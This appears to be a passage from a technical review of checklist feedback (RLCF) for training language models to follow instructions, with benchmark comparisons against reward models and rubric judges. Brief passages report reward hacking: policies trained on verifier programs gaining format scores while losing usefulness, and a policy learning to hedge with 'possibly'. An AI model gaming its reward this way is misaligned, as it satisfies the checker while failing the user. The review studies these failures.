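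Xie and colleagues then used the classifier's predictions as the reward in GRPO. The policy's average checklist score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. It reached 0.594 when the 8-billion-parameter model judged by writing verdicts instead, which took 10.7 times as long. The judges differed in training as well as size, since the classifier had learned from GPT-4o's labels and the larger judge hadn't. A developer has to pay for those labels before training the classifier, but needs only about 15,000 of them for 1,000 questions with two responses each and seven or eight checklist items per question.

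Liu and Wang train small models both to write the checklists and to grade with them. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a checklist for each of 41,388 preference pairs and grades the two responses separately, without knowing which one the dataset marks as better. The checklist and gradings become training examples only if the marked response scores higher, which happened for 73.2% of the pairs. In about 20%, the other response scored higher. Some of those labels may be wrong, but even a strong model's checklists often reverse a recorded preference. RLCF has no such labels to check against, so any reversed pair that passes the filter goes into training.

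### A larger teacher and fixed pairs

Besides the cost, one limit Viswanathan and colleagues name is that the judge is ten times as large as the policy, so the policy may be learning the larger model's preferences as well as the content of the checklists. Access to a large teacher alone doesn't explain the results, because using the same 72B model as a holistic judge led to smaller gains or to losses on the benchmarks. The experiments don't test whether a model could improve by grading its own responses, or whether RLCF could help the strongest models, for which no larger teacher exists.

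The other limit is that Viswanathan and colleagues trained only on preference pairs. The policy writes all the responses in these pairs before training begins, so the judge never scores what the policy writes later. If the policy learns to include the word "dense" but starts to write clumsier sentences, no new pair will correct it. They suggest using checklist scores in algorithms that grade fresh responses throughout training, as Xie and colleagues have since done with GRPO. Each update then has to wait for the judge to score the new responses.

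## Checklist feedback compared with reward models and holistic judges

RLCF labels preference pairs with a large judge and a checklist, but a reward model or a holistic judge could label the same pairs with much less computing. To find out what the checklist adds, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct several times with DPO on the same WildChat instructions, changing how they decided which response was better. They tried four alternatives to RLCF:

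- Skywork is a reward model with 27 billion parameters. It ranked fourth on RewardBench, the collection of response pairs for testing reward models, in July 2025.
- ArmoRM is a reward model with 8 billion parameters that combines several qualities into one score. It ranked 24th.
- The holistic judge is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also grades the checklist items in RLCF. Here it scores the whole response from 0 to 100, with nearly the same prompt, and the researchers average 25 scores.
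- For UltraFeedback, the same 72B model rates each response on the method's four fixed criteria, and the researchers average the ratings.

A fifth baseline, distillation, trains the policy to imitate the 72B model's responses rather than to learn from preferences. This tests whether a larger model's answers are as useful as its judgments.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
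|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Distillation | 69.8 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 47.9 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Holistic judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

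The IFEval column averages the benchmark's four results. The paper gives Skywork's average as 76.0, but Skywork's four results average 76.4. The InFoBench column pools all requirements. The last four columns are win rates against GPT-4 models, and the controlled versions correct for style or length because judges tend to favour long and heavily formatted responses.

The policies also learned from different subsets of the data. With the reward models, the researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference in reward, while RLCF keeps the pairs that differ most on a single checklist item. The UltraFeedback run also used a lower final learning rate because that made this baseline slightly stronger.

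### What the comparison supports

The checklist's advantage is clearest against the holistic judge. When the same 72B model graded responses with a checklist, the trained policy scored higher on all six measures, by between 3.4 points on IFEval and 8.0 on InFoBench. Without a checklist, the policy scored lower than before training on five of the six.

Some of that gap may have other causes. RLCF adds verifier programs and samples 25 scores for every checklist item, so a response to an instruction with five items gets 125 scores, compared with 25 from the holistic judge. Sampling 125 scores from the holistic judge would have made the comparison fairer. UltraFeedback's four fixed ratings did better than the single overall score on every measure except IFEval, so splitting the judgment into separate criteria seems to help even when the criteria are the same for every instruction.

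Distillation lowered five of the six results, so exposure to a larger model doesn't explain RLCF's gains. But a drop of almost 19 points on Arena-Hard is surprising for a policy trained to imitate a stronger model. Poor settings for this run may be part of the reason.

The comparison with the reward models is much closer. RLCF is the only method that never falls below the starting model, but Skywork beats it on Arena-Hard by 55.1 to 54.6 and on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 41.5 to 37.1. ArmoRM and UltraFeedback also beat RLCF on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Without corrections for style or length, Skywork gains an average of 4.5 points across the four benchmarks and RLCF gains 3.3.

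The title *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* therefore claims more than these results support. They favor checklists when the goal is to follow explicit conditions or to avoid scoring lower on any benchmark. A developer who mainly wanted better conversational responses would choose Skywork on this evidence.

Even the claim that RLCF never does harm rests partly on very small differences. With exact grading, RLCF raised the share of IFEval's 541 prompts on which the policy met every condition from 72.5% to 72.6%, a gain of one prompt. That gain could easily be noise, and so could Skywork's average loss of 0.9 points. The claim also applies only to the instruction-tuned model with candidate-based lists. When training started from the base model, RLCF slightly lowered the plain Arena-Hard win rate and reduced the style-controlled rate from 24.1% to 21.6%.

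Skywork's IFEval results include one larger change, a drop from 72.5% to 68.0% in the share of prompts on which its policy met every condition under strict grading. Under lenient grading, that share rose from 75.0% to 75.8%. The policy probably met the conditions about as often as before but added introductions or formatting that made some responses fail strict grading.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the comparison. InFoBench and FollowBench grade separate requirements, much as RLCF does, and IFEval grades with code, as RLCF's verifier programs do. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a judge compares whole responses, which is closer to the human comparisons that reward models learn from. Each kind of feedback did best on the benchmarks that resemble it. RLCF's gains still matter, since users care whether a model meets their conditions, but a different selection of benchmarks could easily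 have put Skywork first.

The experiment also covers only one model family and two reward models, both from 2024. Later tests on Llama and OLMo models show that RLCF works outside the Qwen family, but not whether it beats reward models there. Viswanathan and colleagues didn't test Constitutional AI or similar methods that use written principles.

### How each scorer handled three pairs

Viswanathan and colleagues also give the scores from Skywork and the holistic judge for the three pairs of responses they print, which concern the Spanish translation, the word "dense" and dyspraxia in the fire service.

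| Pair | Skywork | Holistic judge | Verifier program | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish: correct / jumbled | 25.5 / 0.0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95.2 / 0.0 |
| "Dense": good / good | 33.1 / 8.0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97.3 / 96.6 |
| Dyspraxia: on topic / drifting | 77.2 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | – | 83.6 / 13.6 |

On the Spanish pair, the holistic judge makes the same mistake as the program and gives the jumbled response full marks. Its score may reflect only that the response attempts a translation. The judge with the checklist has to assess whether the translation is accurate and complete, and it gives the same response 0.

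Skywork also ranks the Spanish pair correctly. Training uses only the differences between scores, so its seemingly low score of 25.5 for a perfect translation doesn't matter. Its mistake is scoring one good sentence 25.1 points above another in the second pair, almost exactly the difference between its scores for a correct translation and gibberish. A filter that keeps the pairs with the largest differences would treat the two pairs alike, and DPO would then train the policy to prefer one harmless description of a forest to another. The checklist scores for these sentences differ by only 0.7, so RLCF would almost certainly discard the pair.

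The researchers chose these three examples from 130,000 pairs to illustrate their argument. None shows the complete checklist score ranking a pair wrongly, though this must happen sometimes. Three pairs are also too few to show how often any scorer fails.

### Why more accurate reward models can train worse instruction followers

On RewardBench, the reward models mostly beat the checklist scores. The table shows how often each scorer gave the higher score to the response that the benchmark marks as better.

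| Scorer | Difficult conversations | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| ArmoRM | 76.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Checklist | 80.7% | 71.4% | 88.5% |

On easier conversations, ArmoRM scored 96.9% and the checklist 90.0%. The checklists in this test came from the instruction alone, so lists that also draw on sample responses, like those in RLCF's training data, might have done somewhat better.

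The checklist probably scores low on safety because it is written from the user's request. Its items check whether the response provides what the user wanted, so when the request is harmful, a refusal fails most of them and a harmful answer passes, even though refusing is often the better response. Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF is not a substitute for safety training. The problem is avoidable, however. In a later comparison of trained models that write their own criteria, safety scores on RewardBench ranged from 59.3% to 86.0%.

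Reward models thus pick the better response more often but train policies that follow instructions less well. This is partly because RewardBench tests conversation, safety and reasoning, and few of its pairs depend on constraints such as using exactly three bullet points. Skywork's high accuracy does carry over to the conversational benchmarks, where the policy trained with Skywork performed best in the group.

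Accuracy also misses an important kind of error. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model "oversensitive" if it gives different scores to equally good responses. In one example, the prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A Skywork model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Farah scored below Jack Sock (−18.8), who didn't win a title there that year. Most benchmarks would miss the gap between Djokovic and Farah because they only compare a better response with a worse one.

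The paper uses two measures to separate these abilities. Let $u$ be the true usefulness of a response, $r$ its reward, and $\epsilon$ the largest difference in reward that counts as a tie. For two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$D = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big), \qquad S = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Here $D$ is discriminative ability, the chance of recognizing that one response is better, and $S$ is specificity, the chance of recognizing a tie.

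A simple model shows how a reward model can have perfect accuracy and still be oversensitive. Suppose usefulness comes in whole-number levels, and the reward equals the level plus noise spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. The noise is too small to push a response past one on a higher level, so every ranking of a better and a worse response is correct. But two equally useful responses almost never get exactly the same reward. For responses on neighbouring levels, the two measures become

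$$D = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S = \epsilon(2 - \epsilon)$$

With a tolerance of 0.1, the reward model recognizes 99.5% of real differences but only 19% of ties. A larger tolerance catches more ties but misses more differences. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, when $\epsilon$ is 2/3. Grouping the rewards into the original levels would bring both measures to 100%.

Real reward models show a similar imbalance. On prompts with several equally good answers, the Skywork model scored 99.2% of the differences correctly but only 42.4% of the ties. ArmoRM scored 93.3% of the differences and 35.4% of the ties correctly. Two rewards counted as tied if they were within 10% of the spread of rewards for that prompt.

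The policy can learn from such false differences if they follow a pattern. In one experiment, the researchers built a reward model from two kinds of preferences: 80% concerned instruction following, and 20% favoured hedged wording among equally correct responses. A policy trained with this reward model got worse at following instructions and eventually filled its answer to a riddle with the word "possibly". When the researchers grouped similar rewards and treated those in each group as tied, the policy hedged less and kept following instructions.

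They also tested grouping with four existing reward models on instruction following and mathematics. Grouping helped by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and did no significant harm in the other 14. In one of those 14, a mathematics comparison, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one run failed, but the drop didn't count as significant because the spread between runs was so large.

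*Discretizing Reward Models* is only indirect evidence about RLCF, because it doesn't test checklists and it trains policies with GRPO, whereas RLCF uses DPO. DPO ignores the sizes of the rewards, so oversensitivity matters mainly by affecting the choice of pairs, as with the two sentences about forests. Like reward model scores, averaged checklist scores rarely tie exactly, although they may differ less when two responses meet the same requirements.

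Some errors also matter more in training than others, depending on what the policy tends to write. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In their simplest case, the number $z_y$ that determines the probability of a response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

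where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the response, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. A response that the policy almost never writes therefore has little influence, however wrong its reward is. On RewardBench, an error on such a response counts as much as any other.

An error in a reward model can even make the policy improve faster. Suppose a policy writes a poor response 48% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and an excellent one 2%, with correct rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.27. The mediocre response's probability grows at a rate of 0.50 × (0.5 − 0.27) = 0.115, about eight times the excellent response's rate of 0.02 × (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.015. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, that response's rate becomes slightly negative, and only the excellent response becomes more likely.

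Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design measures of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation was still sometimes weak, so choosing a reward model without training a policy on it remains unreliable.

Written criteria may be useful in ways that RewardBench does not measure. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, trained two kinds of reward model from the same Qwen3 models and the same preference data. One kind outputs only a score, while the other, PaTaRM, writes criteria for the instruction before scoring the response. With 14 billion parameters, the score-only model was more accurate on RewardBench (89.9% against 87.2%). But when they used both kinds to pick the best of eight responses, PaTaRM's choices were better in 18 of 20 comparisons across two model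 sizes, two sources of responses and five measures. PaTaRM also reasons in writing before it gives a score, so the criteria may not account for all of this advantage.

### Later comparisons with trained checklist writers

RLCF relies on prompts to write and grade its checklists. Viswanathan and colleagues suggested combining checklist feedback with judges that learn from human preferences, and several groups have since done so.

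In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model preferred and rejected responses and had it write criteria that explain the difference. The criteria were hard rules from the instruction and more general principles of quality. The researchers kept the criteria only if the same model chose the response recorded as preferred when it used them. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models, together called Rubric-RM. One writes criteria from the instruction alone, and the other uses them to choose between two responses.

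*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) developed this into Rubric-ARM, which uses reinforcement learning to train the rubric writer and the judge in turns. Each model receives a reward when the judge's final choice matches the recorded preference, so the writer learns which criteria lead the judge to choose correctly.

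*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that reads both responses before it writes criteria. The judge lists their differences, separates the ones that matter from superficial ones such as length, turns the important ones into criteria, and then grades both responses. In training, it receives a reward only if it picks the right response, and the reward is larger when its stated differences match the reference differences. With a reward for correct choices alone, 21.6% of its judgments were correct for reasons that didn't match the reference. With the full reward, the figure was 5.1%.

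All three groups used their models to label DPO pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the table, "repeated rounds" means the improved policy generated new responses for another round of labelling and training.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCF, repeated rounds | 79.5 | 81.8 | 51.1 | 54.6 | 38.9 | 39.2 |
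| Rubric-RM, one round | 79.5 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-RM, repeated rounds | 79.4 | 83.3 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 50.1 | 42.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, one round | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 42.5 |
| Rubric-ARM, repeated rounds | 80.8 | 85.0 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| RightDiff (8B), one round | – | – | 56.4 | – | 47.1 | 42.5 |

Rubric-ARM beats repeated RLCF on every measure, and it beats the original Skywork result on all six after a single round. Its two 8B models replace the 72B model that RLCF uses to write and grade its checklists. Learning from preferences seems to add something that prompting a larger model doesn't provide. But all three papers compare their own method with other people's, and these judges receive both responses at once, whereas RLCF scores each response separately. This difference in scoring could matter as much as the training.

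Only Xu and colleagues trained new policies with RLCF. The extra rounds had mixed effects compared with the original single round. The IFEval average rose from 78.6 to 79.5, but the plain Arena-Hard win rate fell from 54.6% to 51.1%, just below the starting model's 51.3%. The score on WildBench, which uses requests from real conversations, fell from 50.5 to 49.7 but stayed above the starting model's 48.7.

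Liu and colleagues didn't retrain RLCF, but they re-evaluated its released policy on InFoBench. It scored 81.5 and the starting model 76.0, compared with 84.1 and 78.1 in the original paper. The gain of 5.5 points is close to the original 6.0, which is a good sign for RLCF. But both scores are more than two points lower than in the first evaluation, so comparisons across papers can mislead. For example, Rubric-RM's 83.0 is lower than RLCF's original 84.1 but higher than the 81.5 from the rerun.

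On IFBench, another test of instruction following, Liu and colleagues report a score of 28.2 for RLCF's released policy, and Xu and colleagues report the same score for the untrained starting model. Either one round of RLCF did not improve the score or one of the papers has the wrong number. Repeated rounds of RLCF reached 32.0, and Rubric-ARM reached 35.4.

In the RightDiff comparison, Chen and colleagues reuse the 2025 results for RLCF, Skywork, ArmoRM and the holistic judge unchanged and add results for newer methods. They cover only Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where RLCF had its smallest advantage or none. Averaged over the plain Arena-Hard score and both AlpacaEval scores, Rubric-RM and the much older Skywork model tie at 47.1, so written criteria don't guarantee an advantage over a good conventional reward model. RightDiff averages 48.7. Its accuracy on RewardBench is lower than ArmoRM's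 (86.1% compared with 90.4%), but the policy trained with it scored higher than ArmoRM's on all three measures.

Stronger policies have gained much less from RLCF's data. Jian and colleagues used its preference pairs to train Qwen3-14B, which already averaged 89.0 on IFEval and scored 86.7 on InFoBench. DPO on the pairs raised these scores to 89.4 and 87.2. GRPO with rewards from a smaller Skywork model reached 89.8 and 87.8, and GRPO with PaTaRM reached 90.9 and 89.2. The choice of algorithm may explain RLCF's lower scores just as well as the choice of scorer, because the GRPO policies learned from their own fresh responses while the DPO policy learned from fixed pairs.

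## Which instruction-following failures checklist training reduces

A model's average benchmark score can rise because the model misses fewer conditions in long requests or because it formats its responses better, and the average doesn't show which. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates such cases, and Viswanathan and colleagues used it to find out where RLCF helps.

### How FollowBench adds conditions

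FollowBench starts from a simple request and adds one condition per level, up to five levels. For example, a request for five film recommendations becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1, and for five Chinese films from before 1990 at level 2. For most requests, all the added conditions are of the same type.

| Type | What the condition does | Example | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
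| Content | Restricts what the response covers | Only Chinese films | 125 |
| Situation | Gives background that the response should fit | The user works from home with a small child | 110 |
| Style | Sets the tone or manner | In the style of Shakespeare, with some humour | 150 |
| Format | Sets the layout or length | A table with at most 20 words per explanation | 150 |

Another 200 instructions test whether a model can follow the right pattern among misleading examples, and 85 mix several types of condition.

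Jiang and colleagues call the share of conditions met the soft satisfaction rate. Their hard satisfaction rate, or strict success, is the share of responses that meet every condition. Programs grade the tasks with definite answers, and GPT-4 grades the open-ended ones. GPT-4's prompt includes every earlier version of the request, which makes the conditions easier to tell apart. On 100 sampled responses, its verdicts matched the majority of three experts 88% of the time, compared with 79% without the earlier versions.

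### Results by number of conditions

The RLCF results cover the four types in the table, with 107 instructions at each level. They leave out the mixed conditions, which were difficult for most models in the original study and probably resemble real requests most closely. The next table shows strict success for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, after RLCF, and after training on the Skywork reward model's preferences.

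| Number of conditions | Before training | RLCF | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4% | 88.6% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 75.8% | 67.4% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 65.1% | 62.9% |
| 5 | 54.4% | 61.8% | 56.5% |
| Average | 71.4% | 75.3% | 69.5% |

RLCF improved strict success at every level, with the largest gain, 7.4 points, at level 5. However, the gains don't grow steadily with the number of conditions, and they come from a small number of responses. The level 5 gain corresponds to about eight more responses that met every condition, and the 2.9-point gain at level 4 to about three.

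The share of conditions met at level 5 rose much less, from 79.0% to 81.0%. In 100 responses with five conditions each, that means about 95 missed conditions instead of 105, but about seven more responses met all five. RLCF therefore seems to have helped mainly with responses that missed only one condition. The responses that still failed missed about 2.5 conditions each, up slightly from 2.3 before training.

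The Skywork-trained policy's lower average comes entirely from levels 1 and 3. It did slightly better than the starting model with five conditions, so training with this reward model didn't generally make it worse at handling long lists of conditions.

The results differ for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model without instruction tuning. Viswanathan and colleagues compared RLCF with supervised finetuning, which trains the model to imitate the responses in WildChat conversations.

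| Number of conditions | Base model | Supervised finetuning | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 65.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 69.2% | 67.7% |
| 3 | 36.1% | 57.4% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 33.4% | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 40.3% | 28.3% |
| Average | 38.8% | 55.8% | 51.7% |

RLCF did better with one condition, but supervised finetuning did better with two or more, leading by 12 points at level 5. Leaving out the verifier programs raised RLCF's average to 55.3%, but it still trailed supervised finetuning by four points at level 5. This is probably because RLCF takes both responses in a pair from the policy itself. If a base model rarely meets five conditions at once, DPO mostly trains it to prefer one incomplete response to another, while supervised finetuning can train it on complete ones. RLCF did better than supervised finetuning on IFEval and InFoBench, so its disadvantage may be specific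 to requests with many conditions. For those, it makes sense to do instruction tuning before adding checklist feedback.

### Results by type of condition

The next table covers the instruction-tuned model again and adds the policy trained with ArmoRM, the smaller reward model. The last column expresses RLCF's gains as a number of instructions.

| Type | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | RLCF | Additional complete responses with RLCF |
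|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60.0% | 52.8% | 58.4% | 66.4% | 8 of 125 |
| Format | 60.0% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 6 of 150 |
| Style | 87.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 5 of 150 |
| Situation | 78.1% | 74.7% | 71.8% | 80.0% | 2 of 110 |

RLCF's largest gain is on content. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a question about how strong US economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates, with the added condition that the answer consider inflation during the same period. A fluent answer that covered only growth and employment would fail, though a scorer of overall quality might rate it highly. Policies trained with either of the two reward models got better at format and style but worse at content and situation, the two types that depend most on the details of the request.

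The net gain of eight on content instructions could be due to chance. If 18 responses improved and 10 got worse, for example, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven almost one time in five. The overall figure also doesn't show which types of content instruction improved. Only 25 of the 125 are open-ended questions like the one about interest rates, while 50 ask for names or details of events from a document.

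The grader matters even more, as the policies trained with only the judge or only the verifier programs show.

| Type | Before training | Judge only | Programs only | Judge and programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60.0% | 55.2% | 59.2% | 66.4% |
| Format | 60.0% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| Style | 87.3% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Situation | 78.1% | 80.0% | 81.8% | 80.0% |

Performance on format, style and situation improved whether RLCF graded responses with the judge, with programs or with both. Content had the largest gain when RLCF used both, but fell below the starting model when it used either alone. The evidence that checklists reduce failures is therefore more consistent for format and style than for content.

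RLCF's format gain on IFEval also depends on how responses are graded. Under strict grading, in which a program checks the response exactly as written, the improvement in the share of prompts with every instruction followed almost disappears (from 72.5% to 72.6%). This matters if other software has to read the output.

Training on verifier programs alone can reduce one type of failure while increasing others. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports results for five model settings trained this way and tested on ComplexBench, a benchmark with human-written criteria. Format scores rose in four settings, and the average change across all five was a gain of 2.6 points. Scores for wording, meaning and usefulness fell in every setting, by averages of 4.3, 3.9 and 6.3 points.

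### Whether models learn to read the whole instruction

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklist feedback encourages a model to attend to the full instruction, whereas other feedback may encourage it to attend to only parts. This idea fits the results for both reward models, since training with either one made the policy worse at content and situation. It fits poorly with the policy trained with only the judge's scores, which also learned from checklists but still got worse at content.

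"Attend" here may mean that the policy considers every condition when it writes. It may also refer to the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one.

An experiment on the first meaning would add or remove one condition $c$ and leave the rest of the instruction unchanged. The policy's sensitivity to the condition is then

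$$s(c) = P(c \text{ met} \mid \text{instruction includes } c) - P(c \text{ met} \mid \text{instruction omits } c)$$

A policy that always writes short answers will be brief whether or not the instruction asks for it, so both probabilities are high and $s$ is close to 0. This could easily happen with RLCF, since many of its checklists include general items on concision or logical flow. If RLCF raises $s$ more than Skywork's preferences do on the same response pairs, that supports the hypothesis. If it raises both probabilities equally, the policy has only learned general behaviors that satisfy many checklists. Moving the condition to the start, middle or end of a long instruction would also show whether the policy follows it less often in some positions.

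Existing studies mostly look at the second meaning. In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained six models with GRPO, using the number of conditions met as the reward. The largest parameter changes were in the attention modules. In their four examples, words that state conditions, such as "5 words", gained influence on the output. But they don't compare these models with ones trained on another kind of reward, so any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

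Attending to a condition doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it either. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that models generally attended less to the conditions when step-by-step reasoning had made them worse at following instructions. But in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), seven models attended more to the conditions in failed responses to mathematics tasks than in successful ones. A condition may attract more attention because it is hard for the model to meet.

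*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the first meaning. When a response misses some of the conditions in an instruction, the method deletes those conditions from the instruction. The policy then receives a reward for the response under the shortened instruction but not under the original one. Since the response is identical in both cases, the difference in reward depends only on the instruction.

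On FollowBench, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 61.5% to 65.1%, compared with 63.4% when the reward was the pass rate alone. A different judge produced these scores, so they aren't comparable with the 71.4% above. The method also beat the pass-rate reward on the six other benchmarks. These gains are consistent with some failures coming from careless reading, but they could equally be due to the method giving the policy more successful examples to learn from.

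A model trained with checklist rewards can still miss a requirement. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes one that gave a sensible response in ordinary sentence case when the instruction required capitals. The proposed remedy is to have the model write its own checklist before it answers.

### Long conversations and conflicting instructions

FollowBench contains only single requests. In a conversation, a condition may come from a much earlier turn or from the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for the whole conversation. *AdvancedIF* trained Llama 4 Maverick with checklists from a fine-tuned model and measured strict success separately for these cases.

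| Source of the conditions | Criteria per conversation | Turns | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complex request | 7.4 | 1.0 | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| Earlier turns | 6.1 | 7.7 | 51.0% | 56.4% |
| System prompt | 9.8 | 11.2 | 42.4% | 51.5% |

The gain was largest for system prompts, partly because the model had the most room to improve there. As a share of the original failures, the reductions were more similar, at 15%, 11% and 16%. Surge AI supplied the prompts for both training and testing, which may have helped. On MultiChallenge, which has a different origin, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. Training on conversations may not be necessary to improve multi-turn instruction following, since Ye and colleagues' models improved at it after training only on single requests.

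Conflicts between instructions are harder to turn into a checklist. If the system prompt requires French and the user asks for English, no response can satisfy both, so the checklist has to reflect which instruction takes priority. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding instructions whose conditions conflict. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for language models, includes conversations in which the user challenges the system prompt. The model has to keep following the system prompt, and it receives a positive reward only if it meets every checklist item.

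An automated analysis in *ANCHOR* (2026) offers some evidence on why models miss conditions. Of 20,726 failed checklist items in coding tasks, it classified 38.2% as conditions the model had not perceived, 21.9% as conditions it had given too little priority, and 14.5% as partial compliance. Only 5.2% seemed to exceed the model's abilities. When an item concerned which of several instructions should take priority, the model more often seemed to have noticed the condition but given it too little priority. More careful reading might therefore fix many ordinary omissions but fewer failures involving conflicting instructions. However, the analysis inferred these causes from the conditions and the judge's reasoning, so it may not distinguish conditions the model overlooked from those it chose to ignore.

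## Partial credit as a reward in online reinforcement learning

RLCF uses only the order of its checklist scores. In online reinforcement learning, a judge grades new responses at every step, and the size of each score matters too. A response that meets five of six requirements can then earn most of the reward for meeting all six. Dash and colleagues examine when this partial credit helps and when it harms in Soft-RLVR, which uses the pass rate as the reward in GRPO.

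For each instruction, the policy writes eight responses, and the judge answers every item on DeepSeek-R1's checklist once for each of them.

Suppose an instruction has six requirements and the eight responses in a group meet 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 of them. All eight would score 0 if the reward were strict success, but using the pass rate as the reward moves the policy towards the response that met five. A policy that meets all the requirements 5% of the time will produce no response that does so in 66% of groups of eight.

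However, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed deleting unmet conditions from an instruction, point out that two responses with the same pass rate can break different conditions. A response with a lower pass rate may also meet a condition that a higher-scoring one breaks. GRPO makes the whole lower-scoring response less likely, including the part that meets this condition.

### Less noise, but credit for incomplete responses

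Dash and colleagues compare the pass rate with a single "yes" or "no" from a holistic judge. They take strict success as the ideal reward: $S = 1$ if a response truly meets all $K$ items and $S = 0$ otherwise. If $\bar S$ is the true share of items met, the gap

$$\Delta = \bar S - S$$

measures how much partial credit exceeds the ideal reward. It is 0 for a complete response and 5/6 for a response that meets five of six items.

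A judge's sensitivity is the probability of a "yes" when the correct answer is "yes", and its specificity is the probability of a "no" when the correct answer is "no". The holistic judge has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $q$ on whole responses, and the checklist judge has sensitivity $p'$ and specificity $q'$ on single items.

In this kind of training, the update from a response is its reward minus a baseline, multiplied by a direction that depends only on the response and the policy. An error in the reward therefore causes a proportional error in the update, so it is enough to compare each reward's average distance from $S$.

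The holistic reward is 0 or 1, so its squared error is also 0 or 1, with an expected value of $1-p$ for complete responses and $1-q$ for incomplete ones.

The error of the pass rate has two parts. One is variance. A verdict that is "yes" with probability $\mu$ has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is at most 1/4. If the verdicts are independent, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(1-\mu_k) \le \frac{1}{4K}$$

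or at most 0.042 for six items. The other part is bias. The judge answers "yes" with probability $p'$ to an item that the response meets and $1-q'$ to one that it breaks. With $\alpha' = p' + q' - 1$, the expected pass rate of an incomplete response is $1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta$, whereas the ideal reward is 0.

The resulting theorem gives one condition for each kind of response. The pass rate produces an update at least as close to the ideal one, on average, if

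$$S = 1 \ \text{ and } \ p' \ge p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad S = 0 \ \text{ and } \ (1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

Dash and colleagues estimated these quantities by having two open-weight judges grade responses from the untrained policy. They used IFEval's conditions as the checklist items and its exact checks to determine the correct answers.

| Judge | Sensitivity, whole response ($p$) | Sensitivity, one item ($p'$) | Specificity, whole response ($q$) | Specificity, one item ($q'$) |
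|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.477 | 0.873 | 0.662 | 0.717 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.552 | 0.860 | 0.709 | 0.712 |

The first condition holds easily for both judges. For a complete response with six items, using the pass rate instead of a single verdict reduces the 20B judge's expected squared error from 0.52 to 0.03. Much of the benefit comes from recognizing good responses that a holistic verdict would reject.

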